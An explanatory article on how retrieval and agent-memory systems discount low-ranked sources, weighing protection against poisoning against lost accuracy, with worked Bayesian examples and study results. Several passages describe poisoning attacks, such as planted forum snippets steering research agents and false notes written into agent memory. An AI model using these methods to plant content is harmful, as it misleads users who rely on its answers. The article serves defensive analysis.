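# What AI systems lose in accuracy when they discount low-ranked sources

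## What source-based discounting is and how its cost is measured

Source-based discounting means giving a statement less weight, or none, because of where it came from rather than what it says. Many AI systems that read the web, search a document store or consult their own saved notes do this in some form. Designers want it because false and planted material tends to come from low-ranked sources, but it also discounts true statements from those sources.

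Suppose a county closes a footbridge after a flood, and the only published report of the closure is on a retired surveyor's blog about local paths. A walker asks an AI assistant whether the bridge is open. The assistant's search finds the blog post and a two-year-old county tourist page that lists the bridge on a recommended route. Nobody has attacked the system and every part of it works as designed, but the developers set it up to discount personal blogs, so it drops the post and wrongly answers that the bridge is open.

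Real services use instructions of this kind. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service at the University of Iceland, answers the public's questions about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the service before its relaunch. In its web-search mode, the developers' prompt steered the model toward reputable and primary sources and away from blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. The steering was weak, since adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Other forms of discounting are far stronger, largely because they act at a different point in the system.

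### Where a discount can enter

Most systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for the question. A typical pipeline, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe it, has a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, write the process in two lines. For a question q and a collection of documents C, the retriever R returns a small set D = R(q, C), and the generator G produces the answer y = G(q, D). Spelled out, with the ranking step made visible:

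1. **Question.** The user asks something. A deep-research agent, which plans its own searches and writes a long report with citations, breaks the question into many search queries.
2. **Retrieval.** The retriever looks for documents close in meaning to the query. A discount can act even before this step, if the operator admits only listed documents to the store or blocks whole sites.
3. **Ranking.** The system orders the candidates and keeps the top few, usually 20 or fewer. Here a discount lowers a document's score.
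4. **Answer.** The generator reads what survived and writes a reply. Just before it does, a filter or a vote among the documents can remove some of them. The model's own learned preferences, or its prompt, can also lead it to pass over a document that it has in front of it.

An AI agent's long-term memory works in much the same way, with notes from earlier sessions in place of web pages. Site ratings from outside companies and counts of citations or links are inputs to a filter or ranking formula rather than extra steps.

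A hard filter removes every document from sources below a threshold, while a soft weight reduces a document's influence but keeps it available. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses one of the simplest soft weights: score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s), where sim measures how closely document d matches query q and λ is a fixed number for the type of source s. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a gentler one. Moving from the least to the most trusted web domain changes a claim's score by at most 0.35, while the first independent supporting source adds about 0.69, so agreement between sources can outweigh the penalty for a low-trust domain.

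Soft discounting can exclude a document just as hard discounting does, because step 3 has a cutoff. Suppose the surveyor's post matches the walker's question at 0.80 and blogs have a λ of 0.5, so the post scores 0.40. Five tourist pages match at only 0.55 but have a λ of 0.9, so each scores about 0.50. If the system keeps only five documents, it drops the post.

### Origin, reliability, standing and truth

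Discussions of "trusted sources" tend to run together four properties that can come apart.

Provenance is the record of which site, author, account or channel a piece of content came from. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes an agent memory that gives each note a trust level based on its channel. What the user types ranks above web pages, tool output and messages from other agents, which all count as untrusted. The trust level does not depend on what the note says, and Karunanidhi states that an untrusted note may be accurate and a trusted one wrong.

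Source reliability is the share of a source's checkable statements that are true. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates it by turning each claim into a yes-or-no question and comparing different sources' answers. This measures agreement, which tracks truth as long as the other sources don't make the same mistakes. The method can't check a claim that no other source covers, such as the surveyor's report of the footbridge closure, though the surveyor may have an excellent record on matters that others also cover.

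A source's standing comes from its fame or its formal authority. An established source already has wide readership, many citations or a long record. An official source is a government body, international organisation or other institution speaking with formal authority. A marginal source has little standing or track record, whatever its actual reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily standing can be mistaken for reliability. It treats the order of search results as an order of reliability, and names PageRank (Google's link-based measure of a page's importance) and citation counts as possible reliability weights. Its main argument is that attackers find it hard to capture a top position because search companies have fought manipulation for two decades. This is a good reason to think a top-ranked page is less likely to have been planted by an attacker,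 but a much weaker reason to think that an honest page at rank 40 is wrong.

Popularity also doesn't determine which sources an AI system cites. Across 287 web-search answers, Evrópuvefur never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. When Einarsson and colleagues repeated the questions a few days later with a different output format, RÚV received 50 citations, so the omission was specific to one configuration rather than a fixed tendency of the model.

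The user wants to know whether a particular statement is true, which the provenance, reliability and standing of its source do not determine. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each query-page pair by how urgently a person should review it, taking commercial interest into account, and states that the score is not the probability that the page is false. In the footbridge example, the statement is true, although it comes from a personal blog with almost no standing and unknown, possibly high, reliability.

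### Why designers discount at all

Planting a falsehood on the open web is easy. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website with little traffic, ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Another reporter tried to take the title with a rival article and failed, probably, Germain thinks, because other pages had by then repeated the first story.

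Attackers can also plant text on forums and wikis that AI systems already read. Zhang and colleagues ran three open-source research agents on 176 questions and found that user-generated pages, from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. In a simulation, they added about 13 words to the search snippet of one frequently retrieved page. When an agent received the altered snippet, its report mentioned the name the attacker had chosen in 38–51% of runs. Google's spam rules now forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that a planted comment reads like real advice.

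Careless statements also get in through open channels. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. These cases show that open channels are easy to abuse, but they don't measure what share of the statements on them is false.

The other reason for discounting by source is that the text itself often doesn't show whether a claim is false. Karunanidhi wrote 360 false notes into an agent's memory, including one that said the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. A four-stage screen that caught most hidden instructions in other tests refused none of the 360. To catch the playlist error, the screen would have needed the right number already, which would have made the memory unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted comments were, if anything, more fluent than genuine ones, so a filter against odd-sounding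 text would have removed the wrong comments. A system can record which channel a statement arrived through without anyone knowing whether the statement is true. This makes the source label easy to assign, but it also means the label can't distinguish a surveyor's accurate blog post from a liar's false one.

### Attack success rate and benign accuracy

Poisoning is the planting of false content where a system will retrieve it. Researchers usually judge a defence against it by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's phrase appears anywhere in the response. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, also requires that the correct value be missing and that the response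 not be a refusal. An answer that reports both values therefore counts as a successful attack under Jiao and colleagues' definition but not under He's.

Under either definition, a system can reach an attack success rate of zero by never answering. *PRA-RAG* (2026) notes this and therefore aims to minimise attack success while keeping accuracy above a floor that the user picks. In He's experiments on UK building regulations, every defence that included a final fact-checking layer met the registered target for attack success, but did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions. These defences also lowered accuracy on clean questions by as much as 74 percentage points. The provenance filter in the same study achieved its low attack success rate by removing every document that was not on an approved list, without assessing the content.

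A second measure, benign accuracy, is how often a system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it. Shen and colleagues report it beside accuracy under attack because a defence can discard helpful documents even when there is no attack. Jiao and colleagues add a clean filtering rate, the fraction of good retrieved documents that the defence removes by mistake. This rate is useful but incomplete, because it counts removing the only page that gives a fact the same as removing one of six that give it, though only the first removal loses the answer.

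Benign accuracy can mislead as well. In the invented test below, established sources contain the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and only marginal sources contain the answers to the other 10. The defence is a hard filter that removes all marginal sources, including all the attacker's pages.

| System | Attack | Correct, of 90 widely covered | Correct, of 10 on marginal sources only | Correct, of 100 | Attacker's answer given |
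|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No | 86 | 8 | 94 | 0 |
| No filter | Yes | 50 | 4 | 54 | 40 |
| Hard filter | No | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| Hard filter | Yes | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |

The filter cuts the attack success rate from 40% to zero and lowers benign accuracy from 94% to 87%, a loss that many designers would accept. The loss falls entirely on the ten questions that are not widely covered, where the filtered system misses all eight that the unfiltered system answered correctly. On the widely covered questions, the filter gains one correct answer because it removes distracting pages.

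If a share m of the questions depends on marginal sources, the change in benign accuracy is (1 − m) × (change on covered questions) + m × (change on the rest). When m is 10%, an 80-point drop on the questions that depend on marginal sources lowers the average by 8 points. When m is 2%, the same drop lowers it by 1.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of 100 questions.

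### Tests in which the loss can appear

When every model scores near the ceiling on a benchmark, the scores hide differences between the models and are a poor guide to their accuracy under other conditions. *RAGStress* (2026) compared five models whose accuracy without any documents ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. Given clean documents, all five scored between 98.6% and 100%. One of them, DeepSeek R1, fell from 99.9% to 50.4% when the documents contained factual errors.

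Quality scores can be just as insensitive. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated domains, the average grade of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They warn that the grade mostly reflects how well the model writes and depends little on which sources it used, and that the block removes community expertise along with poisoned content. One of their unattacked reports, on Mexican food in Austin, cited a personal website's list of restaurants, a restaurant's own site and a thread on a local Reddit food forum. If the forum were blocked, the report would still read well, but it would lose a first-hand account from someone who had eaten there.

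Some tests are designed so that discounting cannot reduce accuracy. *ReliableRAG* (2026) adds three documents to each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In its ideal setting, it gives each of these documents a credibility score of 1 and gives Wikipedia documents a 10. Every low-rated document is therefore false, so discounting never reduces the weight of a correct one.

The remedy is a mixed-provenance test, in which low-rated sources carry true statements as well as false ones. Karunanidhi built two such tests. The first marks the poisoned notes as untrusted, along with about a fifth of the harmless, irrelevant ones, so about 95% of the notes marked untrusted are not malicious. The second contains no poison and marks the notes that hold the answers as untrusted. The first test still makes the defence look better than it is, because the true notes that the defence suppresses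 are irrelevant to the answer. Only the second can show what happens when the defence discounts a true statement that the answer depends on.

Interpreting even a mixed test requires checking what reaches the model. In one test, a legitimate amendment to the regulations was left off the approved list, and accuracy did not measurably fall because the filter leaked. It blocked the amendment's text, but the wording still reached the model through summaries that the system had made while indexing, just as the poisoned text had.

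Assessing any discount requires knowing how large the loss is and whether it falls mainly on views outside established and official channels. Karunanidhi argues that once a discount is strong enough to exclude untrusted material, the loss grows in proportion to the share of questions whose evidence comes from untrusted sources. If that share is 10%, the system loses about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Karunanidhi did not measure the share for any real deployment, and measured losses range from undetectable to nearly total.

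The Icelandic evaluation gives a first hint of who bears the loss. The outlets that reviewers flagged most often as poor sources also had the most right-wing and most nationalist audiences. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their five reviewers, all specialists in EU affairs, may have views on the referendum question, though the team asked them to judge editorial standards, not political positions. Even if every flag was deserved, a filter built from those flags would have removed more from one side of the referendum debate than from the other.

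## How much a statement from a weak source is worth

The accuracy a system loses by discounting a source depends on how much that source's statements are worth. Probability theory gives an exact value in the simple case where a question has two possible answers and the sources answer it independently. There, a source that is right 65% of the time deserves a little over a quarter of the weight of one that is right 90% of the time.

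### The log-odds weight

Suppose the footbridge is either open or closed, and the system starts out thinking the two equally likely. A walker who is right with probability p reports that it is closed. If the bridge really is closed, the chance of getting that report is p. If the bridge is open, the chance is 1 − p. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on "closed" by the ratio of these two chances:

odds after the report = odds before × p/(1 − p)

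A second walker who went to look separately multiplies the odds again by his or her own ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the system can give each source the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and add up the weights on each side. The heavier side is the better answer, and the gap between the two totals is the logarithm of the odds that it is right.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush introduced this weight in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), a paper on how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their judgements. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that no rule does better than a vote using these weights. However the sources split, one of the two sides is right, and the weighted vote always picks the side more likely to be right.

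| Share of answers that are right | Weight (natural log) | Independent 65% sources needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 8 |

Below 50% the weight turns negative, because on a two-way question a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer.

The proof assumes even starting odds and independent sources. Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence a serious restriction, because anyone who knows the starting odds, such as how rarely bridges are closed, can add their logarithm to the total.

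### Five walkers against a register

Now suppose the county keeps a register of closures that is right 90% of the time, and the register lists the bridge as open (answer A). Five walkers, each right 65% of the time, went there independently and report that it is closed (answer B). A has a weight of 2.20, and B has a weight of 5 × 0.62, or 3.10. The gap of 0.90 corresponds to odds of about 2.45 to 1 in favor of B, or a probability of 0.71. A system that ignores the five walkers chooses A, and in cases like this it is wrong 71% of the time.

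Such cases are rare, however. If all six sources answered a long series of questions, the walkers would outweigh the register only when all five contradicted it. If four contradicted it and one agreed, their net weight would be only 1.86. All five would contradict it on about 1.6% of the questions. The best possible rule would therefore score 90.7%, against 90% for the register alone, and few benchmarks could detect the difference.

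The walkers' reports matter far more when the register has no entry for the bridge. A system that goes with the majority of the five is right 76% of the time, while one that has discarded their reports can only guess or decline to answer.

### When the five are copies

Suppose instead that only one walker went to the bridge, and the other four read that walker's post and repeated it. They would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so their posts add no evidence. The five posts count as one, B's weight drops to 0.62 against 2.20, and the probability that B is right falls to 0.17. The system that ignores the blogs does well in this case. One that counts every post as separate evidence gets the answer wrong, and an attacker who puts the same claim on five sites relies on this mistake.

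Li, Dong and colleagues, in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, say copying is common in deep-web data, meaning databases that people reach through search forms. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, illustrate the damage with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source has all five right. Two others copied from a third and added some errors of their own. A plain majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong because the copied errors get the most votes. Without the two copiers, the vote gets four right.

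The method finds copiers by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. Suppose sources have an error rate of 20%, each question has ten possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. By the method's formulas, each shared true answer then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40. Because this requires separating true answers from false ones, the method alternates between estimating which answers are true and which sources copied. It works less well on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one possible false answer and a shared error multiplies the odds by about 4.

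A copier may still check some things itself, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote rather than always deleting it. If a source copies each entry with probability c, they multiply its vote by 1 − c for each source it copies from. Suppose the four later walkers each repeat the first one 80% of the time and otherwise check for themselves. The five then have 1.8 votes between them, and B's probability is about 0.25. (An exact Bayesian calculation gives 0.21.) Even fairly loose copying is enough to make the register more likely to be right than the walkers.

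A system that discounts all blogs handles copied reports correctly but not independent ones. It would do better to check how each blogger learned about the bridge, which a source's rank doesn't show.

### Standing in place of reliability

The formula requires a value for p, which most systems don't have, so many use a source's standing instead, such as its search rank in *ReliabilityRAG*. But *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* argues that reputation doesn't indicate how reliable little-known sources are.

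Small errors in p can reverse an answer. With the five independent walkers, the system chooses B only if it rates each walker above about 61%. Marking them down from 65% to 60% because they are unknown makes it choose A. It also chooses A if it overrates the register, treating it as 96% reliable instead of 90%.

A single reliability figure can also hide what a source is good at. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, use a pregnancy test to explain the more general measure, which divides the chance of a positive result when the woman is pregnant by the chance of one when she isn't. Suppose the retired surveyor from the earlier example posts about only half of all closures, but on any day when a bridge is open, the chance that he wrongly reports it closed is 1 in 1,000. By the same measure, his report multiplies the odds of closure by 500. If the bridge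 is closed on 5% of days, his post raises the probability of closure from 5% to 96%. The county may be highly reliable on most subjects, but its two-year-old tourist page would list the bridge whether or not a flood had since closed it, so the page has a ratio of 1 and no weight on this question.

Errors in p do less harm when there is plenty of independent evidence. Hahn and colleagues point out that beliefs still converge on the truth if the system misjudges how strong each piece of evidence is, as long as it gets the direction right. A system that rates the walkers at 55% gives each of them a weight of 0.20, so it needs 11 more reports on one side than on the other to overrule the register. Walkers on a busy route could eventually provide that margin. At a weight of zero, no number of walkers would be enough, which is a strong argument for a soft weight over a hard filter. On a remote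 path with one or two reports, though, an underestimate can do as much harm as a weight of zero.

### Short track records

An operator who checks statements instead of relying on standing has a different problem, because most sources have made very few statements that anyone can check. *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of biographical facts in which 607,819 contributors made 1,372,066 claims, or just over two each. Someone with a single checked claim scores either 0% or 100%. The log-odds formula turns those scores into weights of minus or plus infinity, so a blogger whose one checked claim happened to be right outvotes everyone else.

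A source that is right 65% of the time needs about 40 checked statements before its measured accuracy is two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and many personal blogs will never have that many.

The usual remedy is to pool each source's record with an average for sources of its kind. Berend and Kontorovich's version gives a source with k correct statements out of m the weight log((α + k)/(β + m − k)), where α and β act like extra correct and incorrect statements added to its record. In the table below, the average is 65% and counts as ten extra statements, so α is 6.5 and β is 3.5.

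| Checked statements | Raw share correct | Pooled estimate | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0 of 2 correct | 0% | 54% | 0.17 |
| 2 of 2 correct | 100% | 71% | 0.89 |
| 9 of 10 correct | 90% | 78% | 1.24 |
| 90 of 100 correct | 90% | 88% | 1.97 |
| 900 of 1,000 correct | 90% | 90% | 2.17 |

A blogger with nine correct statements out of ten gets little more than half the weight of a large site with the same percentage. If the average is right, this is fair to small sources as a group, since some of those that got nine out of ten right were lucky. But an excellent small source gets less weight than it deserves until someone has checked more of its work.

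A new source's weight depends mostly on the assumed average. With an average of 50%, a source without a record gets a weight of zero, so the system ignores it. An operator who takes the average from a sample full of spam sites will undervalue every honest new source. Li, Li and colleagues add that nobody has a settled way to choose how many earlier statements the average should count for, and that one number may not suit every source.

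Pooling does help, as Berend and Kontorovich found when they simulated votes among five experts. They drew each expert's ability at random and ran 100,000 trials for each setting. When the pooled rule's assumptions about the experts matched the way the simulation drew their abilities, it beat both alternatives at every sample size. In a separate test with a fixed set of abilities, it was still best for very small samples, but raw percentages did better from about 13 checked statements per expert.

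Dropping small sources altogether increased the average error of estimates in a test on real data. Li, Li and colleagues used the edit histories of Wikipedia's city population figures, treating each editor as a source. They removed every editor with fewer than 1% as many claims as the most active one, which discarded 20.74% of the claims and cut coverage to 88.07%. Their own method keeps the small sources but gives them little weight until there is enough data to judge them, and it beat the existing methods on four real datasets. Their results support giving less weight to sources with short track records, but not excluding them.

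### Agreement in place of truth

Checking statements by hand is expensive, so some systems rate a source by how often others agree with it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* used this method to rate a breaking-news account on X at 0.660, but the account's true reliability on the 244 posts tested was 0.738. The paper attributes the less accurate checks on this account to a shortage of other sources covering such recent events. Measured in log-odds, the account lost about a third of its weight, partly because it reported events before other sources did.

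Scoring sources by how often they agree with a fallible majority underrates good sources, even when everyone covers the same questions. The majority of five independent walkers is right 76% of the time. A source that is right 90% of the time will agree with that majority on only about 71% of two-way questions, because it also disagrees when it is right and the majority is wrong. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who use a similar method, estimating an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with the expert. An operator who knows the majority's error rate can correct for it if the errors are independent, but the correction fails when sources copy one another. In the example of the five researchers' employers, Dong and colleagues note that a system that weighs sources by accuracy but ignores copying would rate the copied source and one of its copiers as the most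 accurate of the five. It would then give their shared errors even more weight.

A system can also compare a source's statement with what it already believes, and trust the source less if the statement is surprising. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of a reader who sees an acquaintance claim that vaccines cause autism. It seems sensible for the reader to take the claim slightly more seriously and trust the acquaintance less.

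The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this idea into a formula. The system updates its belief in the claim with the odds rule above, using its average trust in the source as p. It then shifts its trust toward the levels of reliability that would have made the statement more likely, given what it believed beforehand.

Lowering trust in a source because its reports are surprising can cause errors when those reports are true. Suppose the bridge is closed, but the system gives this a starting probability of only 10%. Its trust in the surveyor starts at 0.67, the average of the starting distribution that Hahn and colleagues use. When he reports the closure, the system's belief that the bridge is closed rises to 18%, but its trust in him falls to 0.55. He goes back the next day and reports the closure again. Belief rises to 21% and trust falls to 0.47, so the system now treats his reports as more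 likely to be wrong than right. His third correct report therefore lowers its belief to 19%.

Hahn and colleagues compared simulated agents that updated their trust in this way with agents that assumed every source was right 66% of the time. They tested networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents, with evidence that was actually right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. The two strategies were about equally accurate, but judging sources by their claims made polarisation worse. Among agents that didn't communicate, some groups that updated their trust split into near-certain believers and near-certain disbelievers, while groups with fixed trust never did. Communication increased the splitting, especially in large networks.

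Adjusting trust in a source according to how well its claims fit one's existing beliefs can sometimes help. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports that such updating did somewhat better than fixed trust when agents began with accurate prior knowledge of how often the claim was true. Updating agents that communicated with each other also learned faster at first. With evidence that was right 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, because some groups of updating agents had settled into lasting disagreement. These agents were far simpler than a language model and dealt with one yes-or-no claim at a time. But a search system that downgrades a site for contradicting the model's existing beliefs makes the same kind of update, and will tend to distrust the sites that could correct it.

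Scoring sources against outcomes, as the makers of a medical test do, is safer than judging their reliability from their reports alone. For example, someone can check a report about a bridge by eventually visiting it. Hahn and colleagues point out that this method doesn't work for one-off events, or for a witness who has never testified before. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading formal models solves the problem of working out a source's reliability from its reports alone.

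### Blocking a site that is mostly right

An operator who knows exactly how reliable a site is still has to decide whether to block it. If 80% of the site's statements are true, blocking it removes four true statements for each false one. Blocking the breaking-news account on X, which had 180 true posts and 64 false ones, would remove about 2.8 true posts for each false one. People who hear that a fifth of a site's statements are false may well want to block it without considering the true statements they would lose.

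Blocking a source can still be worthwhile if false statements do much more harm than true ones do good. If the source is 80% reliable, blocking breaks even when a false statement does four times as much harm as a true one does good. In general, the break-even ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the source's reliability. These are the same odds whose logarithm gives the source's weight. A wrong drug dose could easily do ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and at that ratio it makes sense to block any source less than about 91% reliable. A wrong report that a footbridge is closed sends the walker on a detour, so there is little reason to block a site that is usually right about footbridges.

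The loss is also smaller when other sources carry the same facts. If 90% of the site's true statements appear elsewhere and its false ones don't, blocking it removes only 8 unique true statements for every 20 false ones. The two numbers are equal when 75% of the true statements have duplicates. Independent duplicates still have some value because they confirm one another. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the higher error in the Wikipedia test to the removal of small editors, which left too few claims about each figure for a reliable estimate.

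These calculations treat the 80% as stable, but an attacker can change it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* warns that a reliable source may suddenly publish large amounts of false information if someone hacks its account. Attackers also target particular subjects, so a forum could be 80% accurate overall and almost worthless on which mattress to buy, because sellers plant comments about mattresses. The operator therefore needs the reliability figure for the subject of the user's question. Blocking the forum only for shopping questions would remove most of the planted comments and keep the reports about footbridges.

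## Ranking penalties in retrieval and agent memory

Without a checked record of each source's reliability, designers usually assign one number to each type of source, or to each channel through which a note can arrive, and combine it with a score for the text's similarity to the user's question. Some multiply the two numbers, so a government page unrelated to the question scores zero, while others add them, so the page keeps the points it earns for being official.

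### Multiplying similarity by a source score

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a weight λ for its type of source, using 120 health documents. They chose the weights by judgement, not from data, giving government pages 0.90 and blogs 0.50. A blog post with a similarity of 0.85 therefore scores 0.425 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of only 0.50, which scores 0.45. To outrank a government page, a blog post has to be more than 1.8 times as similar to the question. Since similarity can't exceed 1, no blog post can outrank a government page whose similarity is above 0.56, however well the post answers the question.

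| Type of source | λ | Similarity at which a government page ties with a perfect match from this source |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | None |
| Government | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | 0.33 |

One design ranks pages of unknown origin below user-generated content, so a page is penalized more for missing metadata than for coming from a forum. *MIRAGE* reverses this order, assigning 0.40 to an unknown domain and 0.20 to a forum. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes an entry in TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The entry gives any site missing from its ratings list a score of 0.0, and one of its filters keeps only documents that score at least 0.7, so no unlisted site can pass. The default therefore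 varies widely across the three designs, which matters most for sources without a track record.

For each of ten queries, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them by the weighted score and kept the top five. Precision at 5, the share of those five that matched the query's topic, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 of the 50 results.

The penalty did much less against planted documents. The collection included ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, all labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14. For two queries, one about cancer screening and one about treatment efficacy, the number of planted documents rose from one to two because the penalty pushed harmless low-rated pages out of the top five and planted pages took their places. For example,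 a harmless page of unknown origin with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.280 after multiplication, while a planted user-generated page with a similarity of 0.72 would score 0.288.

The system could also adjust λ after each query, raising it for source types that supplied relevant documents and lowering it for types that supplied planted ones. Over ten queries, the value for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The values for blogs, user-generated, AI-generated and unknown pages didn't change, because the system updates only the types that reach the top five. The gap between government pages and blogs therefore grew from 0.40 to almost 0.50 without any new evidence about blogs. Better feedback would not have prevented this, because the experiment already used the answer key as feedback.

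A milder penalty produced little benefit. On four of the queries, precision was 0.50 without a penalty. It rose to 0.55 when the highest and lowest λ differed by 0.25, and to 0.80 when they differed by 0.65, as they do in the table. A larger difference did not raise precision further.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that all these figures, which come from ten queries and 120 documents, are exploratory. They measured which documents the system retrieved, not whether a model answered correctly, and they counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic. The test could not show what happens when a blog is the only source with the right answer.

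Penalties grow quickly when a system multiplies them. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for teams of AI agents that multiplies similarity by trust factors for the original source, the agent that wrote the note and the chain of earlier notes behind it. Four factors of 0.8 would multiply to 0.41, below Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's value for a blog. A single untrusted source anywhere in that chain lowers a summary's score, even if the summary's other sources are sound.

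Wang and colleagues exclude notes that an agent has no permission to read, but they only demote doubtful ones, because excluding those would discard usable evidence. Their memory returns only five notes per search, so a demoted note may still not reach the agent. The full system succeeded on 90.22% of the harmless tasks in their synthetic benchmark. That figure also reflects its permission checks and its rules for approving actions, so it doesn't isolate the loss caused by the trust factors.

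### Adding a trust term

The most direct measurement of what a ranking penalty costs comes from Karunanidhi, who builds the system tested, an open-source agent memory called Aegis. It scores each note m against a question q with a weighted sum:

score(m) = w_s × sim(q, m) + w_t × τ(m) + smaller terms

The smaller terms cover factors such as the note's age and how useful it has been. The trust value τ is 0 for untrusted channels, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.7 for the user's own conversations, which Aegis labels "internal".

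A short calculation shows how much protection the trust term can give. If the smaller terms are equal, an internal note with similarity s₁ scores w_s × s₁ + 0.7 × w_t, and an untrusted note with similarity s₂ scores w_s × s₂. The untrusted note ranks higher only if

s₂ − s₁ > 0.7 × w_t / w_s

The right-hand side is the head start that trusted notes get. Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so the head start was 0.175.

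Karunanidhi tested these weights on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the answer to each question within roughly 250 exchanges of chat history. Aegis retrieved 15 notes per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from them or declined to answer. Accuracy was 0.850 with a clean memory and fell to 0.300 after Karunanidhi added three plainly worded false notes for each question, which together made up 1.2% of the memory. A false note ranked first for every question, and false notes filled three of the 15 retrieved places.

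The default trust weight made no measurable difference. Accuracy with it was 0.317, two more correct answers out of 120 than without it. The false notes reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was. That outweighed the 0.175 advantage the trust weight gave the genuine evidence. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition and did this calculation only afterwards.

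Another released memory system had a trust weight that did nothing because of a lookup error. According to *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a formula meant to make forgetting depend on trust "has never had an effect". The program looked for each note's author in a table that didn't record authors, so it treated every note as fully trusted. A test of benign accuracy wouldn't reveal either fault, because a weight that has no effect doesn't lower accuracy.

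Karunanidhi next raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the head start to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 0.475, and a false note ranked first for only 2% of the questions. But every untrusted note now loses 0.245 points, and similarity can add at most 0.45. An internal note with a similarity of 0.46 therefore outranks any untrusted note, even a perfect match. An untrusted note with a similarity of 0.54 ranks no higher than an internal note unrelated to the question.

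In that experiment, only the false notes were labeled untrusted, so the penalty couldn't count against a true one. Karunanidhi's two mixed-provenance tests remove this advantage by also labeling harmless filler or the genuine evidence as untrusted.

| Notes labelled untrusted | False notes planted | Trust weight | Correct, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 102 |
| False notes only | Yes | Off | 36 |
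| False notes only | Yes | 0.15 | 38 |
| False notes only | Yes | 0.35 | 57 |
| False notes and harmless filler | Yes | Off | 38 |
| False notes and harmless filler | Yes | 0.35 | 84 |
| The genuine evidence | No | Off | 103 |
| The genuine evidence | No | 0.35 | 5 |

When the untrusted notes included harmless filler, the stronger weight raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000, so the label helped even when it did not identify the false notes perfectly. Karunanidhi treats 0.7000 as an upper bound, however, because the penalty also removed filler that would have distracted the model. Distraction lowers this memory's accuracy even without an attack. On questions that require facts from several sessions, accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.613 when the model read 50 notes instead of 15.

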